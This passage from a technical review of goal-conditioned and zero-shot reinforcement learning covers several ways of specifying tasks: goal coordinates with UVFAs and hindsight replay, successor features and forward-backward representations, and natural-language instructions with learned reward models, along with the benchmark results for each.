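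Those experiments supplied the network with correct values, but in practice an agent has to learn them from experience. Schaul and colleagues tried this on the video game Ms Pacman, where the player moves through a maze and eats pellets. Each pellet was a goal, given by its horizontal and vertical position on the screen. They trained 150 demons on the raw screen image, one per pellet, and built a UVFA from only 29 of them. For five pellets outside the 29, the UVFA's map of values looked much like the map learned by that pellet's own demon. The evidence is mostly visual. They describe the resulting behaviour as decent but give no score.

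A UVFA can also learn directly, without any demons, by updating its estimates after each step for a randomly chosen goal. In experiments, this was prone to instability. A version that based its values on the distance between the state and goal embeddings generalised well after training on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, although it never reached optimal behaviour.

### Learning from failed attempts

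A UVFA still needs some early successes to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of bits. The agent flips one bit per step and must turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. With 50 bits there are more than 10¹⁵ patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never reach the target. It will receive a reward of −1 at every step and learn nothing.

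Their solution, *hindsight experience replay*, is to treat a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the delivery robot sets out for the north-east room and ends up in the south-west room. It has failed, but it has also recorded a route to the south-west room. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a goal and run an episode, with the policy receiving that goal as an input.
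2. Store every step in memory along with the goal and the reward, which is −1 throughout if the attempt failed.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals from the positions reached during the episode. The simplest choice is the final position.
4. Recalculate the reward of each step as if the substitute had been the goal all along, and store these altered copies too.
5. Train the policy and value function on a random mixture of original and altered steps, then start again.

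On the bit-flipping task, a standard algorithm succeeded with up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm handled 50.

To use the method, someone must supply a rule that gives the reward for any goal and another that identifies which goal a given state achieves. Both are trivial with coordinates, and the second just reads off the object's position. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, which means it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

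Relabelling is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The same steps would have led the robot to the south-west room whatever goal it had been given. But relabelling can't produce experience of a different building. A record of a trip through the left door doesn't show what would have happened if that door had been closed, so hindsight replay lets the agent practise more goals without showing it any new dynamics.

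Without hindsight replay, the learning algorithm failed to teach the simulated robot arm pushing, sliding or lifting, but with it the arm learned all three almost perfectly. The best substitute goals were positions that the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight altered copies of each original step. The arm learned sliding almost perfectly only with these goals. Hindsight replay helped even when the target never moved, and the arm learned faster when it practised with many targets than with one.

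Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a reward that increases as the object gets closer to the target. To their surprise, the arm failed at every task with this reward, with or without hindsight replay. The reward penalizes the arm for pushing the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

When transferred to a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five attempts. The camera system's estimate of the box's position was slightly off, whereas the simulator had always supplied the exact position. Retraining the policy with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations raised its success rate to five out of five.

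### Updating every goal at once

Hindsight replay revisits each step with a handful of goals, but in principle every step contains information about every possible goal. As early as 1993, Kaelbling proposed updating the value estimates for all goals after every step, for problems small enough to fit in a table. With a neural network, the obvious method is to copy each step once per goal, which soon becomes too slow as the number of goals grows.

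Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid the copying by moving the goal from the network's input to its output. A UVFA takes the goal as an input and outputs values for that goal alone, whereas their network, LEO, takes only the state and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. One pass can then update all the goals together. To pursue a particular goal, the agent uses only the outputs for that goal.

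With 512 goals, this was 34% slower than learning about a single goal per step, and 264 times faster than copying each step for every goal. The test was Craftax, a game of survival and exploration with goals that range from collecting a piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. LEO made progress on many hard goals where the other methods failed, but it often did worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network dividing its capacity among all 512 goals, because it doesn't receive the chosen goal early enough to devote more capacity to it.

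Training LEO alongside a conventional network that takes the goal as an input gave the best results. For example, LEO learned to collect coal early but clumsily, from occasions when the agent had found coal while pursuing something else. This produced enough successes for the conventional network to learn from, and it eventually became much better at the task than LEO. The conventional network never learned to collect coal when trained alone.

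LEO needs a finite list of goals, but coordinates are continuous. For a four-legged robot in a maze, Matthews and colleagues laid a grid over the floor and replaced each target with the nearest grid point. This loses nothing important if the grid is finer than the tolerance in the reward. LEO outperformed all the other methods tested in a small U-shaped maze and roughly matched the best of them in a larger one. Its disadvantage is that it learns each goal separately and has no output for a goal that wasn't on its list. A UVFA can at least make an estimate for coordinates it has never trained on.

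### How good goal-reaching agents are now

Much recent work is *offline*, meaning that the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't experiment. The usual benchmark is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. The tasks include steering a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through mazes, arranging cubes with a robot arm, and pressing buttons to solve a light puzzle. The recordings have no rewards or labels showing what anyone was trying to do. Some contain only short trips, so the agent has to join pieces of several recordings to cover a long route. The score for each task is the average success rate over five goals.

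The goal in OGBench is usually a complete target state, which for the ant includes the position of its legs, or an image in the versions that use a camera. Success in the mazes depends only on location, so the agent has to work out which part of the goal matters. Park and colleagues also provide a version in which the goal is just the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

When the benchmark appeared, the best of six standard methods succeeded 12% of the time with the humanoid in the largest maze, even with recordings of long trips. Scores are now much higher. The table compares two methods from 2026 with earlier ones, including HIQL, a widely used 2023 method that first picks a nearby subgoal and then an action that leads to it.

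| Task | Main difficulty | HIQL | Best other earlier method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | Long routes | 65% | 78% | 88% (Bae and colleagues) |
| Ant, teleporter maze | Random outcomes | 42% | 53% | 90% (Bae and colleagues) |
| Point, teleporter maze | Random outcomes | 18% | 45% | 99% (Bae and colleagues) |
| Humanoid, giant maze | Routes of up to 3,000 steps | 25% | 79% | 93% (Jeon and Lee) |
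| Light puzzle, 24 buttons | 16.8 million patterns | 4% | 55% | 87% (Jeon and Lee) |
| Four cubes | Order of moves | 62% | 74% | 37% (Jeon and Lee) |
| Eight cubes | Order of moves | 0% | 15% | 5% (Jeon and Lee) |

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, deal with the errors that build up over long distances. A standard method estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of a slightly later one, so an error near the goal can pass through hundreds of updates before it reaches the start. Their method cuts a recorded route in half, then cuts the halves in half, until each piece is one step long. It learns the shortest pieces first and combines them by multiplication. If the value of a route is γ raised to the number of steps, then

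V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

where w is the midpoint. A route of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds of combining. The order matters a great deal. When they trained on the longest pieces first, success in the humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. A second part of the training looks for shortcuts that join different recordings.

The method averaged 64% on the five hardest long-distance tasks, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. Arranging cubes remains difficult, and methods that choose subgoals still do better at it. Task length can't fully explain this, since the cube tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze.

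The multiplication rule also assumes that actions have predictable results, which isn't true in OGBench's teleporter mazes. An ant that enters a black hole comes out at one of three places at random, one of which is a dead end. If a recording contains a lucky jump, a method can treat the black hole as a reliable shortcut. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "path mirage". Their method finds places in the recordings where the future is hard to predict and uses them as landmarks on a map. When it plans a route, it considers everything that could happen after the agent reaches each landmark, so one possible dead end rules out a shortcut. Across all the datasets they tested, it averaged 91% success with the ant and 98% with the point, compared with 43% and 28% for HIQL. When they judged connections between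 landmarks only by estimated distance, success in the ant's teleporter maze dropped from 91% to 44%.

All these agents were tested in the maze where the recordings were made. A score of 98% therefore shows that an agent can reach new places in a familiar environment, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do in an unfamiliar one.

### The message and the network that reads it

A goal coordinate is an input that somebody gives the agent when there is a new task. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is the part of the agent that takes the coordinate as input, and its weights store information about the environment from training. Lists of task specifications sometimes mix the two by including UVFAs alongside coordinates, instructions and demonstrations.

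In Ms Pacman, the goal coordinates supply only a small part of the information the agent needs. Picking one of 150 pellets takes about 7 bits (log₂ 150 ≈ 7.2), which don't describe the walls of the maze or the hidden passages that connect its left and right edges. The UVFA's values reflected both because the demons had learned about them by playing. The same two coordinates would have been useless to a network trained on a different maze.

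This also explains why coordinates seem to take so little work. A sender can write one down in a moment, but the agent can act on it only after extensive experience of the environment, or after somebody else has recorded that experience. This training is spread over every goal the agent will receive. The training per delivery may be tiny for an agent that makes thousands of deliveries in one building, but it could be enormous for an agent that makes one delivery in each of a thousand buildings.

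A goal coordinate specifies part of the reward and none of the dynamics. Schaul and colleagues likewise define a goal as something that changes the reward function but not how the environment works. A UVFA that reaches a new goal is therefore doing a restricted form of zero-shot RL, not zero-shot policy transfer, and it can handle only rewards defined by goals it can take as input.

A coordinate leaves out three kinds of information that an agent may need:

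- **Obstacles.** The position of a room doesn't reveal what stands in the way.
- **Dynamics.** It doesn't reveal that the floor is slippery, that the parcel is heavy or that an action sometimes fails.
- **Constraints on the route.** The standard reward counts only arrival and time. A robot told to reach the north-east room will cut through an operating theatre if that is the shortest way.

The agent can learn the first two from experience as long as the environment stays the same. It can learn the third only if the training reward penalised the forbidden routes, because exploration doesn't reveal what the sender would object to. A more precise coordinate won't help either. The sender needs to send a richer message, such as a reward function, and methods like successor features let an agent act on many rewards that aren't just places to reach.

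### What breaks when the environment changes

Suppose the delivery robot trained for months with the left door open, but today only the right door is open. It receives the same coordinates for the north-east room as before. Its value function still assigns the highest value to going through the left door, so the robot walks there and pushes. If the policy has no memory and always picks the action with the highest value, the robot will keep pushing indefinitely, since it never leaves that state. It fails because its value function is out of date, even though the coordinates are correct. Training in many buildings doesn't solve this by itself, as Grigsby and colleagues found with their shuffled grids.

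An agent can have trouble even when only a building's position on the map changes. *Before We Adapt* tested this in FourRooms, a grid world in which an agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Two learning systems each trained for 100,000 steps in a single room 13 cells wide. Both build a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The experiment then shifted the room 26 or 39 cells along one axis, keeping the same walls, obstacles and rules, and tested the models' predictions there without further training.

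A step forward has the same effect in the shifted room as in the original. But when a room 13 cells wide moves 26 cells, its new horizontal coordinates don't overlap with the old ones. Models given the agent's position and direction therefore received only horizontal coordinates outside their training range, and their predictions got worse as the shift increased. Models given the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction were much more stable, because the shift didn't change those distances.

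The coordinates in this experiment gave the agent's own position, and the experiment measured one-step prediction error rather than success in reaching a goal. But a goal coordinate is a location on the same map, so the same problem should arise. The agent will head for the wrong place if the sender uses the room's old coordinates, and the network will receive numbers unlike any it has trained on if the sender uses the new ones.

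One remedy is to give the goal relative to the agent, such as "6 cells east" instead of "column 32". Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly gave their robot arm's policy the target's position relative to the object. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that relative position is enough for the cart and pendulum, since the right push depends only on how far the cart is from its target. The policy for their block-stacking arm also needs the absolute position, because moving the gripper 5 cm to the left requires different joint movements depending on where the arm is.

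Relative coordinates can't compensate for a new layout. *Before We Adapt* also rearranged the obstacles without moving the room. Models that received only position and direction couldn't detect the new obstacles, so errors near those obstacles were to be expected. Distance readings reveal an obstacle beside the agent, but not one around the corner.

Coordinates stop being useful when every episode takes place in a new world. Craftax generates a new map for each episode, so a location that had a tree in one may be under water in the next, and a target state from one world may not exist in another. Matthews and colleagues therefore gave their agents goals such as standing next to a tree or having five pieces of wood. A program can check these conditions in any world, and many different states satisfy them, but the agent still has to find a tree for itself.

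## How can an agent be given a reward it has never seen?

A reward function can express preferences that a goal state can't. Suppose a strip of lava lies across the delivery robot's shortest route. The robot can cross the lava in 4 steps or walk round it in 7. Both routes end in the same state, with the parcel in the right room, so a sender who specifies only that state hasn't told the robot whether to avoid the lava.

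A designer could add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has touched lava, and the goal could then require the flag to be unset. But the designer would have to think of this before training, and the goal would ban lava outright, so the sender still couldn't ask the robot to avoid lava unless the detour is very long.

Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that an agent that has learned to reach target states can't use that knowledge to avoid forbidden states on the way or to reach the nearest of several targets.

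### Rewards as weighted features

In 2017, Barreto and colleagues introduced a more flexible approach called *successor features*. It assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

The features φ count events that somebody might care about, such as delivering a parcel or touching lava. The weights w set the value of each event, so a new task is a new list of weights.

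The successor features of a policy, written ψ(s, a), are the feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A discount factor usually shrinks later events, as it does with rewards. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the same weighted sum of their totals:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose the robot has learned one policy for each route, and ignore discounting. The features are deliveries, contacts with lava and steps.

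| | Feature totals | Value with weights (10, −5, −1) | Value with weights (10, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, across the lava | (1, 1, 4) | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 | 10 − 0 − 4 = 6 |
| Route B, round the lava | (1, 0, 7) | 10 − 0 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 0 − 7 = 3 |

The robot should go round the lava with the first set of weights and across it with the second. It can switch without any new experience, because the feature totals stay the same. The detour takes 3 extra steps, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty for touching lava is more than 3.

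An agent with several stored policies can act on new weights through *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that this does at least as well as the best stored policy. It can do better because the agent may switch between policies, but it may not be optimal. If a sender rewarded only contact with lava, the robot's stored policies would have a value of at most 1, even though the robot could earn more by staying in the lava.

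Borsa and colleagues replaced the list of stored policies with a single network. It takes as an extra input the weights z for which a policy is optimal, and outputs that policy's feature totals:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

The input z selects a policy and w determines how much its results are worth. If z equals the new task's weights, the network estimates what the best policy for that task would achieve, much as a UVFA does. Such estimates are reliable only if similar weights lead to similar values. If z instead takes the weights of each training task in turn, the agent chooses among policies it learned in training, which help only if they suit the new task. An agent can consider both kinds of policy and pick the action with the highest estimate.

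### Turning any reward into one vector

With successor features, a designer normally has to choose the features in advance, and a robot that might have to go anywhere would need a feature for every location. Touati and Ollivier's *forward-backward representation* (FB) learns the features instead.

FB is built on the *successor measure* M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted time the agent will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It is the special case of successor features with one feature for every state. Multiplying the time spent in each state by that state's reward and summing over states gives the value for any reward function.

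A complete table of M would be enormous, so FB approximates it with two networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

The forward network F represents the agent's likely future from s, and the backward network B represents the ways of reaching s′. The frequency of s′ in the training data is ρ(s′), and z is a vector that identifies the policy. Substituting this into the sum gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data

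The agent keeps only the vector z_r, the *task vector*, from the reward function. FB defines policy z to always pick the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the agent sets z to z_r, the policy always picks the best action according to its own value function, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this works for every bounded reward if F and B are exact.

Training uses no rewards. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random task vector and some recorded steps, then adjusts F and B so that their predictions from one state agree with their predictions from the next.

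Goals and demonstrations can also become task vectors. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula below for demonstrations.

| Prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|
| Reward function r | Average of r(s)B(s) over states from the training data |
| Goal state g | B(g) |
| Goal state g, avoiding certain states | B(g) minus λ times the sum of B over the states to avoid |
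| Demonstration | Average of B(s) over the states in the recording |

The constant λ sets how strongly the agent avoids the forbidden states. The demonstration needs only states, because the agent has already learned what its actions do. Averaging treats every state the expert visited as equally rewarding and discards their order. The transformer that Raparthy and colleagues trained instead processes the states and actions in sequence. An FB agent can follow a long recording closely by using a new vector for each short stretch.

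The task vector represents a reward, whatever the prompt. F and B contain what the agent learned about the dynamics from its training environment.

Touati and Ollivier tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms Pacman. With long enough vectors, it reached single goals about as well as an agent trained only to reach goals. It also found its way to a target around forbidden areas, and to the nearer of two targets, although they support these harder tasks with example routes rather than success rates. Short vectors blurred the reward, so with only 25 numbers, the agent in the four-room maze often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it.

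### A humanoid that accepts all three kinds of prompt

Tirinzoni and colleagues used FB to build Meta Motivo, a behavioural foundation model that controls a simulated humanoid with 23 moving joints. An agent that moves such a body at random mostly falls over, so they added about 29 hours of human motion-capture recordings to the training. A second network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent received a bonus for movements that resembled the recordings.

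They then tested the model on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 recorded motions that it had not trained on. The table compares it with specialists trained separately on each task, and with a larger version of the model.

| Prompt | Measure | Specialists | Meta Motivo | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Average return | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Target pose | Success rate | 98% | 48% | 66% |
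| Recorded motion | Success rate | 94% | 83% | 84% |

Meta Motivo came closest to the specialists when following recorded motions. This doesn't show that demonstrations are the best kind of prompt, because each test used a different measure and the recordings came from the same collection as the training data. The model did poorly on movements unlike those in the training data, such as movements on the ground.

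Meta Motivo did better when 50 human evaluators compared clips of it and the specialists performing the same tasks. The two solved a similar share of the reward tasks, even though the specialists earned much higher returns. The evaluators found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of those tasks and the specialists more human-like in only 4%. The reward functions had no term for natural movement, but Meta Motivo had learned it from the recordings. So a specification can omit a preference that the agent's training data already supplies.

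Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds to handle a new reward: 7 to label sample states with rewards, 3 to compute the task vector and 2 to run the episode. A planner with ideal knowledge of the physics achieved a return of 178.5 but needed at least 30 minutes per episode. The larger version of Meta Motivo matched that return without planning.

The model senses only its own body, so it can't navigate around obstacles or handle objects. *METATRON* (2026) describes a later humanoid controller whose prompts instead specify positions for some body parts at chosen future times. Short programs turn a task into a stream of these prompts, and coding agents can improve the programs without retraining the controller.

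### Supplying the reward

To compute a task vector from a reward function, the agent needs a sample of states labelled with their rewards. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, follow common practice and label 5,120 random states for each test task. A program can do the labelling if the reward is a formula, but that is a lot of states for a person to judge. In principle, far fewer might be enough, because the paper's task vectors usually have 50 numbers, and 50 suitably varied states would determine them if the reward were an exact weighted sum of the features and every label were accurate.

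Sometimes nobody can label states with rewards in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives the examples of live user feedback and electricity prices. In its method, the agent acts on a trial task vector, observes a reward and updates its estimate of the true vector after every step. It favours vectors that it expects to yield a high return or to lead it to states whose rewards are still uncertain. The paper tests the method only in a 9-by-9 grid, as a proof of concept.

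### Rewards that the features cannot express

Even perfect reward labels don't help if the features can't express the reward. In the lava example, a sender who wants the robot to keep the parcel upright has no weight to adjust for this. FB has the same problem, even though it learns its features. Touati and Ollivier note that it treats any part of a reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

Longer vectors can express more rewards, but Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that to represent the successor measures exactly, the vectors need at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. A robot with 5 actions in a grid of 100 cells would need 500 numbers, and one in a continuous space would need infinitely many. With any shorter vectors, the estimated values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

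Zheng and colleagues also question whether training converges to the right answer. F depends on the policies, which depend on F, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. In an environment with three states, FB still had noticeable errors after 100,000 updates. Their alternative, *one-step FB*, predicts only how the policy that collected the data would behave, then uses those predictions to choose better actions. This removes the circularity, but the resulting policy may not be optimal if a task needs more than one round of improvement.

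On a simulated four-legged robot, one-step FB scored 645, compared with 246 for ordinary FB. On a two-legged walker it scored slightly lower, 379 against 400. Both did poorly at reaching goals in a large ant maze, scoring 30% and 25%. The goal-reaching method of Bae and colleagues reached 88% in a still larger maze, which suggests that methods that accept a wider range of rewards can be much worse at reaching plain goals.

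Simply making the vectors longer causes another problem. Most methods practise on random task vectors, and Bendib and colleagues proved that these become less informative as the number of dimensions d grows. For a random task, the variance in return between policies averages

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where each λ measures how much the agent's possible behaviours differ along one direction. If they differ along only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return, so the agent has little to learn from.

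Bendib and colleagues have the agent practise on tasks that resemble behaviour in the recorded data. They add up the features along short stretches of the recordings, turn each total into a task vector and draw new practice tasks from a distribution fitted to these vectors. This improved performance by 20% on average and beat random sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or more dimensions, random sampling almost completely failed on two of the three simulated robots, while the new method remained fairly stable. However, the method may neglect behaviours that are possible but rare in the recordings.

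### When the dynamics change

A reward prompt contains no information about the dynamics, so it can't correct an agent that has learned the wrong dynamics. An agent trained in several environments may average their dynamics, as Grigsby and colleagues found with their shuffled grids. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in rooms whose doors and walls moved between episodes. When the correct action from one position differed between layouts, FB learned a compromise that was wrong in all of them.

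The first method, Belief-FB, gives the agent a reward-free recording of random exploration in the new environment. A transformer compresses the recording into a vector that describes the dynamics, and F takes this vector as an extra input. A second version, Rotation-FB, also assigns different regions of the space of task vectors to different dynamics, so policies for one layout interfere less with policies for another. The table gives scores in environments with unseen dynamics.

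| Method | Information about the dynamics | Four rooms | Point in a maze | Ant in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | None | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 |
| FB with environment label | An arbitrary label | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | A recording | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | A recording | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 |

In the training environments, the agent with labels scored 0.90, 0.92 and 780. It had learned what each label stood for, but a label for a new environment gave it no information. The recordings were useful because they showed the effects of actions.

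The agent receives data from the test environment, so this isn't zero-shot policy transfer as Kirk and colleagues define it, despite the paper's title. In effect, the recording is a second task specification that covers the dynamics, while the reward prompt covers the goal. Someone has to collect a recording for each new environment, and recordings shorter than a full episode of 100 steps gave poor results. Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration might not reveal enough in more complex environments.

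Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) propose a message with explicit weights for the dynamics in *Robust Successor Features*. Their method assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are a weighted sum of known patterns. For the delivery robot, one pattern could describe the building with the left door open and another the building with the right door open. The weights (1, 0) or (0, 1) would then specify which door to use. The value becomes

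Q = p · τ · w

where w contains the reward weights, p contains the dynamics weights and τ is a learned table of feature totals for the current state, action and policy. In a grid world, the agent chose correct actions 93.6% of the time in unseen combinations of reward and dynamics, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. The sender needs to know the dynamics well enough to supply p, and the method can't describe a change that isn't a mixture of the known patterns.

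Even when the dynamics don't change, an agent may misjudge actions that are missing from its training data. Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset and tested FB on reaching two targets. FB overestimated the value of moving left and reached neither. A version that assigned lower values to actions absent from the data reached both. Its advantage over ordinary FB grew as datasets got smaller.

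### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some tasks don't fit any reward function of this kind, because adding up rewards state by state can't capture a preference about the overall pattern of visits. Suppose the robot should divide its time equally between four rooms. If one room gives more reward than the others, the robot will get the most by staying there, and if all four give the same reward, it will get just as much by staying in one room as by dividing its time.

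*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to objectives that depend on this pattern. Ordinary FB tends to produce policies that always take the same action in a given state, which is a disadvantage when the best behaviour is varied. The extension, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of the task vector then controls how random the policy is. Actions are completely random when the length is zero and nearly fixed when it is close to the maximum.

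Usually, no formula turns such an objective into a task vector. In a simple two-dimensional environment, Bagatella and colleagues sampled 1,024 vectors, predicted which states each vector's policy would visit, and chose the vector that best met the objective. Soft FB scored 0.90 on pure exploration, compared with 0.37 for ordinary FB with the same search. On an objective with a constraint, Soft FB scored 0.65 and ordinary FB scored 0, although Soft FB's result varied widely between training runs. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards.

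This search stretches Touati and colleagues' definition of zero-shot RL, and it depends on accurate predictions of which states each policy will visit. Soft FB needed an additional generative model for those predictions to get its best results, and without that model it scored 0 on the constrained objective.

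## What does an instruction in words tell an agent, and what does it leave unsaid?

Many people who couldn't write a reward function can say what they want in a sentence. The delivery robot can be given a sentence instead of a room's coordinates. A sentence can also refer to an object by its kind, as in "pick up the pig", so the same instruction works in a newly generated world. But most sentences are vague about details that a coordinate or a reward function would specify.

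### How a policy reads a sentence

A policy that follows instructions, written π(a | o, l), chooses an action a based on the observation o and a text instruction l. An encoder first turns the instruction into a list of numbers. Early encoders summed the vectors of the words or read the words in order with a recurrent network, while later ones use a model pretrained on large amounts of text.

The policy then combines these numbers with what the agent sees. The simplest way is to join the two into one long input. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, instead let the sentence adjust the network that processes the image:

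output = max(0, (1 + γ) · feature + β)

Each feature measures how strongly a pattern appears in one part of the image, and the sentence determines γ and β. For example, the word "red" could amplify the features that respond to red objects and suppress the others.

Words, like coordinates, get their meaning from training. In reinforcement learning, the same behaviour earns a reward under one instruction and not under another. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded actions, and each recording comes with a sentence. Either way, the agent learns a word only if the word affects which actions are rewarded or demonstrated. A robot that always sees one cup and has to pick it up can succeed without learning the word "cup".

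### Following an instruction for the first time

An agent that has learned to visit pigs, visit sheep and pick up pigs has seen every word in "pick up the sheep", but may still fail to carry out the instruction. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Oh, Singh and colleagues studied this problem in a 3D world based on Minecraft, with seven types of object and a layout that changed in every episode.

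Their network turns each verb-object pair into an embedding. They added a training objective that rewards the network for making analogies:

φ(pick up, sheep) − φ(pick up, pig) ≈ φ(visit, sheep) − φ(visit, pig)

If "visit pig" is at (1, 1), "visit sheep" at (1, 3) and "pick up pig" at (4, 1), the analogy places "pick up sheep" at (4, 3), although the agent has never practised it. A universal value function approximator fills the gaps in a table of values in a similar way, but uses multiplication instead of addition. Two further loss terms keep different tasks apart, since the network could otherwise satisfy every analogy by putting all the tasks at the same point.

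| Unseen task | Success without analogies | Success with analogies |
|---|---|---|
| New pair of verb and object | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| "Interact with" a new object | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| New number of repetitions | 24.9% | 94.5% |

In the second row, "interact with" meant picking up some types of object and transforming others, but the instruction didn't specify which were which. The agent could succeed because Oh and colleagues made analogies only between objects of the same group, so the training objective supplied that information.

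They then gave the agent lists of instructions, such as "visit the cat" followed by "pick up 2 pigs". The agent earned a reward for completing the list in order but received no signal when it finished an individual item. A second network, the meta controller, keeps a pointer to the current instruction. At each step, it decides whether to reconsider what the agent is doing. If so, it moves the pointer forwards or backwards or leaves it in place, and then chooses a skill. It can also interrupt an instruction, for example to open a treasure box that has just appeared, and resume afterwards.

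The agent trained on lists of four instructions and completed 95% of those lists. On lists of 20, it completed 75% when the instructions were familiar and 56% when some were new. A 95% chance of completing each successive group of four would give about 77% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), close to the observed 75%, so the longer lists seem to have been no harder per instruction. A controller that could change skills only after finishing the current one completed none of the long lists, because it wasted time searching for boxes that hadn't appeared. One that reconsidered at every step completed 18% of the long lists with new instructions and often moved on before it had picked up enough pigs.

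### Who decides whether the agent obeyed?

Oh and colleagues could program a reward for each instruction because their simulator tracked the position of every pig. Writing such a program gets much harder as the language gets richer. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which the agent could satisfy in many places and orientations, wherever the irrelevant blue blocks lie. A program that recognises every correct result has to interpret the language itself.

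Bahdanau and colleagues instead learn the reward from examples. They train a *reward model*, which takes an instruction and a state and estimates the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. Its positive examples are instructions paired with correct final states, and its negative examples are states that the agent reaches during training. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the estimate exceeds 50%. As the agent improves, more of the negative examples are actually successes, which would corrupt the reward model. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discard the negative examples that look most like successes, and discarding 75% worked best.

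In a grid world with 990 possible instructions about the relative positions of blocks, this agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent with a programmed reward. When the experimenters kept 10% of the instructions out of training, the agent did just as well on those. However, the instructions were in a simple formal language, and the best results required more than 100,000 examples. With 8,000 examples, the agent succeeded 60% of the time.

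A harder test used 36 instructions for arranging blocks into shapes, without a programmed reward. People judging by eye found that the agent built the right shape in 58% of episodes. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks but only 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

Bahdanau and colleagues also separated understanding an instruction from being able to carry it out, by making all the red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of these instructions were still achievable. The reward model could still recognise a correct result, and further practice with its rewards raised the agent's success to 69.3%. Like a coordinate, the instruction was still correct after the dynamics changed, but the agent's knowledge of how to act on it was out of date.

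In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) removed the need for examples of success. They used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text, and rewarded the agent when the camera image matched the description of its goal. This worked for balancing a double pendulum but not for spatial relations. As a blue object approached a yellow one, the match with "yellow object close to a blue object" improved, then got worse at the closest point.

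CLIP was better at finding the objects than at judging where they were relative to each other. Mahmoudieh and colleagues therefore used it to locate each object, turned the locations into captions for thousands of images with simple rules ("the red block is left of the yellow block"), and trained a new model on the captioned images. Agents trained with the new model's rewards learned three manipulation tasks about as well as agents trained with rewards based on the objects' true positions.

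They then trained one policy to imitate agents that had learned 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, and tested it on 18 tasks that included a blue block, a colour absent from training. The policy scored 22.4 points per episode when given a sentence, 17.2 when given the number of the most similar training task, and 14.8 with no instruction. The sentence helped, but much of the score came from general experience of moving blocks.

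By 2026, the usual approach was to train a policy by imitation first and add rewards later. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It learns to copy recorded robot movements, each paired with a sentence, and reinforcement learning can then refine it. *PF-RL* (2026) describes the standard set-up for this second stage, in which the reward is 1 if the state completes the task in the instruction and 0 otherwise, so a person or an automated check must still judge whether the task is complete.

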